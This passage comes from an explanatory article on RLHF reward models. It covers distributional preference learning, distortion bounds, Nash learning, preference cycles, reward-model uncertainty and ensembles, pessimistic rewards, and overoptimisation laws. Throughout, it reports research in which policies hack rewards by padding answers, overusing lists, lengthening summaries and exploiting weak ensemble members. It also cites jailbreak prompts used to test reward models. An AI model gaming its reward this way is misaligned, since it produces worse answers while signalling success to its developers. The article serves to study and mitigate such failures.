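where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, spreads probability over a fixed set of utility values. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, as before. If people disagree about a response in many different comparisons, the model can fit the data better by giving it a wide spread. A single pair is not enough, and all three groups in the table above would give this model the same data.

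The researchers tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic in which judges chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A model trained on both halves isn't given the criterion for each comparison, so the criterion is hidden context. The researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer to each prompt above a safe one. They also measured how often its scores matched people's choices of the more helpful of two responses to a harmless prompt.

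| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

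The cautious versions rank responses by the 1st percentile of the distribution instead of the mean. A harmful answer may have a high mean because it is helpful, but the two sets of labels conflict, so its distribution is wide and its 1st percentile is low. When responses were ranked by their means, both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did, so learning a distribution did not help by itself. The improvement came from using the low end of the distribution, which also lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points.

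The models' estimates also reflected the conflict, even though the models were given no explicit information about it. In the version that predicts a mean and a spread, the response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when the training data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it covered both.

The experiment tested reward models on pairs of existing answers and did not train a policy, so it doesn't show that a chatbot trained this way would resist jailbreaks. A policy trained with the cautious models would still receive a single number for each response, in this case a percentile. The cautious models do better because of how they produce that number.

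### What a divided population can be guaranteed

Even if comparisons can't reveal average utility exactly, they may reveal enough to avoid a very bad choice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss in average utility with a ratio called distortion. This is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy a method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost.

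In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each judge chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, so judges make more mistakes when they care less about which response wins. A judge whose utilities for two responses differ by $d$ picks the one they prefer with probability $\sigma(\eta d)$, where $\eta$ measures how reliable judges are.

Dividing the utilities in the example by 10 fits them into this range. At $\eta = 10$, members of the majority pick B only 73% of the time because their preference is weak, while the minority almost always picks A. B's share falls from 80% to 58%. B still wins, although its average utility is 0.08 and A's is 0.20. At $\eta = 1$, judges are so unreliable that the majority is almost evenly split, and A wins 53% of comparisons. Judges' mistakes therefore carry information about how strong their preferences are, which perfectly reliable judges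 would not provide.

With one comparison per judge and many possible responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}.$$

This is about 1.08 at $\eta = 1$ and 5 at $\eta = 10$. The proof uses a population much like the one in the example, with a small group that strongly prefers one response and a large group that slightly prefers all the others. The group sizes make every comparison an even split, so the data can't be used to identify the response with the highest average utility.

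If nothing limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this bound, and for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, or twice the bound. If the KL divergence between the two policies is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$. In the construction that shows this, judges mostly compare A or B with a third response that the reference policy almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons and so fits the rare ones between A and B less well, even though A and B are the only responses the policy can realistically choose between.

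Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential growth to this mismatch. They analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. Its distortion grows only in proportion to $\eta$ when the compared responses come from the reference policy, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. When the responses come from elsewhere, the loss grows with the size of the mismatch. The team, which includes Haghtalab from the earlier paper, concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree.

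That is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses, but less so for recipes such as Rufus-Air, whose reward model learned from other models' responses. Nobody has reported how large the mismatch is there. Both papers also give worst-case bounds for idealised judges rather than measurements of any deployed model.

### Asking each judge for more

Part of the problem is that each judge reports so little. Halpern and colleagues describe one population in which everyone is indifferent between two responses and another in which half strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. If each judge makes only one comparison, both populations split evenly. Two comparisons per judge are enough to recover the whole mix of preference types under some conditions on how preferences are structured. The time a judge takes to choose can also carry information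 about the strength of the preference.

Developers could also ask judges how strong their preferences are. On the five-point scale Lambert describes, judges can say that one response is "much better", that it is better, or that the two are tied. Using these grades in training would separate the first two groups in the example, provided that judges mean similar things by "much better". They might not, since Ziegler's labellers often used a ten-point scale differently from one another.

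### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose the policy has a third possible answer, C, which splits the 80% who prefer B to A:

| Share of judges | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | B | A | C |
| 40% | C | B | A |
| 20% | A | C | B |

Each judge has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle, with 80% preferring B to A, 60% preferring A to C, and 60% preferring C to B. As with the earlier cycle, no set of scores can match these majorities.

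The Borda counts are 0.6 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for A, and a Bradley-Terry model fits scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. It therefore predicts that B beats C 57% of the time, when 60% of judges prefer C. It also predicts that C usually beats A, when most judges prefer A.

A pairwise preference model avoids this by reading both responses together and outputting the probability that a judge would prefer the first. It can learn all three majorities because it doesn't have to score each response separately. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that such a model becomes a Bradley-Terry model if its output depends only on the difference between two separate scores, one for each response.

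This leaves the policy without a score to maximise. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos and colleagues, replaces the score with a game between two policies. Each writes a response, and the one whose response the judge prefers wins. Training looks for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In the example, this policy gives answer C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. Every answer wins half its comparisons against this mixture, so no other policy can win more than half. In practice, developers add a KL penalty for both players and train the policy against its own responses.

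Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee with one comparison per judge, even with a limit on KL divergence. But it still uses only the winner of each comparison. If A and B are the only options and judges always pick their favourite, it gives everyone B, as the scalar reward model does. Its mixtures may also be unwelcome where consistency matters, for example if a chatbot agreed to help some people with a request but refused others.

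Preferences between policies can form a cycle even when a single score per response captures every preference between responses. In an example from Munos and colleagues, responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the higher number always wins, so the number itself can serve as the score. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. All three policies have the same average score, 5, but they form a cycle because they are compared by how often they win rather than by their averages.

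### How common cycles are

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulates populations in which random shares of people hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and finds a cycle in about 6% of them. The paper also proves that if every judge ranks the responses at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real judges share many opinions, such as a dislike of obvious errors, which should make cycles rarer.

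*Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds much higher rates of cycles in a different setting. It treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between language models. At least one cycle appears in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers searched many sets of three measures for any cycle, and speed and accuracy conflict more than most people's opinions do. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' own choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings, much like the three groups of judges above.

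None of these figures comes from people comparing chatbot responses. Such cycles would often go undetected in ordinary preference data anyway, because finding one requires comparing all three pairs among the same three responses. Datasets with only two responses per prompt can't contain a cycle, and a single judge's ranking of several responses can't either. The evidence supports treating cycles as a real limit on scalar scores, but not as a common cause of failure in RLHF.

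### Someone has to choose a rule

Defenders of scalar reward models can reply that a developer who releases one policy for everyone has to combine people's preferences somehow. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect way to combine rankings, so the Borda count should be compared with other rules rather than rejected just because it has a fault.

This reply works well for the example with two answers. One number per response, 2 for A and 0.8 for B, would represent average utility perfectly. The reward model gets the order wrong because its labels don't record strength of preference, and adding outputs to the model would not supply that information.

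There are also reasonable alternatives to average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first higher, because it gives more weight to those who would be worse off. Developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model get something close to the Borda count, whether or not they have considered the alternatives.

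The reply is weaker where people don't all need the same answer. In the example, giving each group its favourite instead of giving everyone A would raise average utility from 2 to 2.8. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy that takes account of which groups a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Measured against the best single choice for each group, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with this policy and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

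Coffee is a much simpler case than text. The method also requires information about which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use, and its guarantees are weaker for small groups, which provide fewer comparisons. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised answers may reinforce what people already believe. A scalar reward model could personalise too, if developers added information about the user to its input. But developers still need a rule that covers everyone for decisions that affect people other than the user, such as whether to explain how to make a weapon.

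## How confident the reward model is

When a reward model gives two responses the same score, it predicts that a judge would pick each half the time. The scores may be equal because judges compared many similar pairs and split evenly, or because the training data contained nothing like either response and the scores happened to match.

More comparisons would remove a reward model's uncertainty about unfamiliar responses, but not the uncertainty that comes from real disagreement among judges. Statisticians call the first kind epistemic and the second aleatoric. Distributional preference learning tries to capture the aleatoric kind. Duan and colleagues' Bayesian reward model allows for both. It uses one probability distribution for the factors that describe a response, to cover ambiguous preferences, and another for the weights that turn those factors into a score, to cover doubt about what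 the weights should be. An ordinary reward model has a single value for each factor and weight.

### What the gap between two scores leaves out

The earlier scores of 2.0 and 0.6 imply an 80% chance that a judge would prefer the first response. The last layer can produce a score from any hidden state, even when the response is very unlike the training data, so the 80% may be based on thousands of similar comparisons or on none.

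*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure epistemic uncertainty in reward models, puts an interval around each score. The lowest plausible chance of winning comes from pairing the bottom of the first response's interval with the top of the second's, and the highest comes from doing the reverse:

| Margin of error on each score | Plausible gap | Chance that a judge prefers the first response |
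|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 73% to 86% |
| ±1.5 | −1.6 to 4.4 | 17% to 99% |

An ordinary reward model would output the same two scores in both cases.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Suppose a policy writes 64 equally good drafts, and the reward model scores each one with a random error that averages zero. The draft with the highest score is then the one with the largest upward error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that draft's error averages about 1.4 points with 8 drafts, 2.3 with 64 and 3.0 with 512. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the general bound for $n$ drafts, $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, which grows slowly but without limit.

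Unfamiliar drafts make this worse because their errors are larger. Suppose 56 of the drafts resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 8 don't, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. The largest error averages about 1.1 among the 56 and 2.8 among the 8, so best-of-n sampling will usually pick one of the 8, even though those 8 are no better than the rest.

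In reinforcement learning, an overestimate can also lower the reward for good responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example, a prompt asks for a brief and practical tip. One of the four responses does this and scores 8. Another is long, full of bold text and repeated buzzwords, and gets an unreliable score of 20.

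The average score is 9, so the padded response gets an advantage of +1.66 and the helpful one gets −0.15. Training therefore makes the helpful response less likely. If the padded response had scored 4, the average of the other two scores, the overall average would have been 5 and the helpful response would have been 3 points above it.

### Reward-model ensembles

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models (an ensemble) on the same comparisons, with different random starting weights and data orders. The models should agree when the data determine a response's score, but they may extrapolate differently on other responses, so the spread of their scores serves as a measure of uncertainty.

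Reward model scores have no fixed zero, so the members of an ensemble can appear to disagree when only their zero points differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore add a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

The policy still needs one number, so developers also need a rule for combining the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three. Here is what each gives for a response that four members score 1 and the fifth scores 6:

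| Rule | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the five | 2 |
| Worst case | Lowest of the five | 1 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | Average minus 0.5 times the variance | 0 |

A response that all five members score 1.5 would lose to this one under the mean and beat it under the other two rules.

Coste and colleagues treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in one version of the data they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them.

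With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 drafts per prompt, all three rules improved the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, where the gold score eventually fell as the learned score rose. The two cautious rules showed no such decline.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. The policy also exploited weak members of the ensemble. With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their average, but only by about 20% when it optimised the uncertainty-weighted score.

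The results are strong, but the artificial noise was random. Real labellers can share a preference for longer answers or confident wording, and every member of an ensemble will learn that preference from their comparisons.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. For each task, they turned each model into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

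The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Similar test accuracy was therefore weak evidence of how the models would behave when someone optimised their scores.

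The researchers compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one. On summaries of Reddit posts, with best-of-n sampling and the largest reward models, these were the win rates against the policy before optimisation:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining runs | 90% |

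The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the members' mistakes. A language model not trained on that data also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list format, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the posts. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors.

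Penalising disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble doesn't correct errors they all share. If all five members give lists an extra point, the variance between their scores doesn't change, and neither does the penalty. Averaging the scores doesn't remove shared errors either. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, half from mistakes that all members share and half from independent mistakes of its own. Averaging five members reduces the variance to $0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6$, and adding more members can't bring it below 0.5.

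Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can lead the policy to produce responses for which all the models in the ensemble extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

Using more varied models doesn't guarantee a solution either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a policy for solutions that four language models from different developers judged correct, averaging their log-probabilities of answering "Yes". Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell while the average reward kept rising. (One of the four was the policy itself, and the test used a plain average rather than a cautious rule.)

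### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of five full reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one. It also needs five pretraining runs if its members are to differ as much as Eisenstein's did. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) treated these requirements as a reason to look for uncertainty estimates that could be added to an existing reward model.

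RewardUQ compares four cheaper designs. One trains several small output networks on top of a shared language model, and another trains several sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's existing weights. A third randomly switches off parts of the hidden state and measures how much the reward changes. The fourth is a Bayesian linear layer, which gives the uncertainty of a response with hidden state $h$ as

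$$u = \sqrt{h^\top H^{-1} h}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} (h^+ - h^-)(h^+ - h^-)^\top,$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets how uncertain the layer is before training.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, and there are 99 training pairs whose responses differ by 1 in the first entry and not at all in the second. With $\lambda = 1$, a response with hidden state $(1, 0)$ has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with $(0, 1)$ has an uncertainty of 1, because no training pair differed in the second entry. The uncertainty therefore roughly measures whether the training data covered a response, provided the network gives unfamiliar responses unfamiliar hidden states.

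The researchers trained the four designs on three preference datasets, using base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their main measure rewarded correct predictions for which the two responses' intervals didn't overlap, and penalised wrong ones. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but trailed the small output networks on one dataset. The choice and size of the base model mattered more than the design. Designs that left the language model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They deliberately didn't train policies, so the ranking may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

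Pan and colleagues train one reward model to predict a range of likely ratings for each response. They treat the width of the range as noise, and multiply the response's advantage by

$$\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{noise variance}}.$$

A wide range therefore pushes the padded response's advantage towards zero. But the formula still subtracts the ordinary group average, which remains 9 in the example, so the helpful response keeps a negative advantage.

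Their reported experiments cover only fixed datasets. On the half of the HelpSteer test responses with the narrowest ranges, the predictions explained 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with 36% for a random half without uncertainty estimates and 53% for the best alternative. Since the ranges come from the spread of ratings, they may partly reflect disagreement between raters rather than the model's unfamiliarity with a response. The researchers calibrate the ranges on data like the training set and acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable when the policy moves far from that data.

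### Deriving a pessimistic reward

The rules that Coste and colleagues tested look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They start with a distribution $p$ over the possible rewards for a response, such as the scores from an ensemble. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays for the change in KL divergence. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

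$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \,\big\}.$$

To solve this, define a distribution that shifts weight towards low rewards,

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\, e^{-r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]}.$$

Substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}].$$

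The first term on the right is never negative and is zero when $Q = Q^*$, so the minimum is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}].$$

If $\beta = 1$ and a response has two equally weighted reward estimates, 0 and 4, its average reward is 2, but its pessimistic reward is $-\log\big((1 + e^{-4})/2\big)$, or about 0.675. A response whose reward is known to be 1.5 scores 1.5 by either method, so it loses to the uncertain response under the average but beats it under the pessimistic reward.

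When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free and it gives the worst case. If $p$ is a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule. The table applies the exact formula and this normal approximation to the estimates 0 and 4, whose variance is 4:

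| $\beta$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −18 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | −98 |

The approximation can fall far below the lowest estimate, as the uncertainty-weighted rule did in the five-member example. Hahami and colleagues, who report no experiments, point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation as a default because a small ensemble gives little information about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. For simplicity, they set $\beta$ equal to the policy's KL penalty coefficient, though they note that the two can differ. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the exact formula would be almost the worst-case rule, and the approximation would be unusable for estimates as far apart as those in the example.

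Uncertainty can also raise a reward. The same paper derives a Bayesian version with the signs reversed, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which gives 3.3 for the same two estimates. Developers choose pessimism because they expect optimisation to favour responses with overestimated rewards.

### Good but unusual responses

A pessimistic reward penalises an unfamiliar response whether it is good or bad. The response with estimates of 0 and 4 might be worth 4, but the policy will learn to prefer the safer response scored 1.5. If the policy stops writing responses like the first, judges never see them and the uncertainty remains. Coste and colleagues also warn that the worst-case rule can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

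If the average estimate were the best prediction given the evidence, choosing the response with the highest average would produce the best results on average, and pessimism could only make them worse. The argument for pessimism therefore depends on reward models overestimating some unfamiliar responses, or on bad answers doing more harm than good ones do good. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that a suitable form of pessimism beats best-of-n sampling in a simplified setting with normally distributed responses. But *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is already optimal under mild conditions if the goal is to win pairwise comparisons rather than to raise average reward.

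Caution in one stage of training may also fail to make the next one safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines the assumption that keeping a policy closer to its reference during training on fixed data makes later online training safer. It finds that this can instead increase reward hacking in reasoning models when the hacking comes from responses unlike the training data. This result concerns conservative policy training, not the pessimistic formula above.

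The effect of an uncertainty penalty also depends on which kind of uncertainty it measures. Lowering the reward where annotators disagree discourages contested answers, even when the reward model has plenty of data on them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) estimates disagreement between models and between annotators separately before combining them, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents. The tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, not language models.

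Developers can instead ask people to label the responses on which the reward models disagree, as Christiano's team did with video clips. This would let a good but unusual response earn a reliable score. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), however, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that, for language, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. They suspected that their reward models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

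## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of people to test whether a rising score still reflects better responses, as Coste's team later did. The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

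The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Here is what best-of-n sampling picked for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
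| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score varies erratically on a single prompt and follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many. The gold model is also an imperfect judge, since it preferred the pothole to the sponge. The experiment measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that any gap between the gold model and what people want is additional.

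### Two laws and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and set the original policy's average gold score to zero. The average gold score then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that Gao and colleagues fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, $a$ measures how quickly optimisation pays off at first, and $b$ how strongly the proxy's errors eat into the gain.

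The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \text{with a gain of } \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, which gives

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \text{with a gain of } b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ (numbers chosen for easy arithmetic), the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or the best of about 150 samples. The gain would return to zero at $d = 4$, but that would take about 24 million samples per prompt. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats and returns to zero by 55 nats.

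The researchers chose both laws because they fit the data, and neither comes from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n law using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they then tested it with 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

### What moves the peak

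Larger reward models did better. As they grew, $b$ shrank smoothly, while for reinforcement learning $a$ stayed nearly the same. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. Proxies of every size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help either. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

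In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about as large for both. The larger policy therefore did not find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. It had less to gain from training because it started from better responses. The experiments covered only these two policy sizes, both far smaller than current frontier models.

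In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. The penalty limited how far the policy drifted, much as stopping training early would have. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. It is consistent with the finding by Coste's team that training against a single reward model required a penalty strong enough to hurt performance.

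KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a policy can move far from its starting point in directions that affect neither score. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score.

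The law also gives a prediction about collecting fresh comparisons during training, as Ziegler's team did. Suppose developers split a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The extra term $b\,d\log k$ is the benefit of the new labels. It can't grow indefinitely, because the law breaks down for very short rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

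### Selection on noise

Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores would appear even if the reward model had no systematic faults. Suppose the proxy score $S$ is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are normally distributed around zero with the same variance. Because $X$ and $Z$ have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so responses that score 4 have an average true quality of 2.

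The general formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the error in the score has three times the variance of quality, a gain of 4 in the score brings a gain of only 1 in true quality. Researchers call this regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean.

But the fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher score still means higher quality on average, no matter how noisy the reward model is. Noise of this kind can slow the rise in the gold score but can't make it fall. Since Gao's gold scores did fall, at least one of the assumptions must have been wrong. Either the errors had a very different distribution from the one assumed, or they depended on the response.

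### How true quality can fall

Gao and colleagues think most of the decline came from extremal Goodhart, where the reward model's scores become unreliable on responses unlike its training data. For example, a preference for longer answers might be sound within that data but fail for answers longer than any in it.

The errors don't have to favour bad responses on average for this to happen. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses are familiar to the reward model, which scores them perfectly, and their quality is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are strange responses with a quality of −1. The reward model's errors on these average zero, but have a standard deviation of 3. Keeping only responses above a minimum score gives:

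| Minimum score | Share of strange responses | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.49 |
| 2 | 7% | 2.15 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.55 |
| 4 | 94% | −0.68 |

As training pushes the score higher, the quality of the responses rises, peaks and then falls below where it started. Almost no familiar responses are good enough to score above 4 on merit, so strange responses that the reward model overrates by a large margin take their place.

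A test on ordinary comparisons would barely reveal the problem. Only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs contain a strange response, so getting all of those pairs wrong would lower the reward model's accuracy by about two percentage points.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy away from such responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

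A policy can exploit such errors by writing an absurdly overrated response very occasionally and otherwise behaving exactly as before. Compare two reward models. Under the first, the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. Under the second it is $e^{-t}$, a light one. In each row below, the policy raises its average score by about 10 points or more:

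| Score of the rare responses | How often the policy writes them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the KL divergence required stays at about 10 nats. With the heavy tail, it falls towards zero as the responses become rarer and more extreme, so no penalty coefficient is high enough to rule the strategy out. The other 9,999 responses in 10,000 are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

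They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true quality of the best policy without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found one at 2.24, compared with the Llama model's average of 0.33. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points while diverging from the Llama model by 13 nats, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the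 possible sequences, so it can't rule out others that would gain more for the same divergence.

The theorem shows that damaging policies exist, but training might not find them. Reinforcement learning has to sample a response before it can reinforce it, and the reference policy would produce the responses in the table's second row about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the declines measured so far. Kwa and colleagues think that Gao's gold scores fell because error and quality were not independent, as in the example with strange responses. They add that the KL penalty can't fully explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

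### How much improvement the data can support

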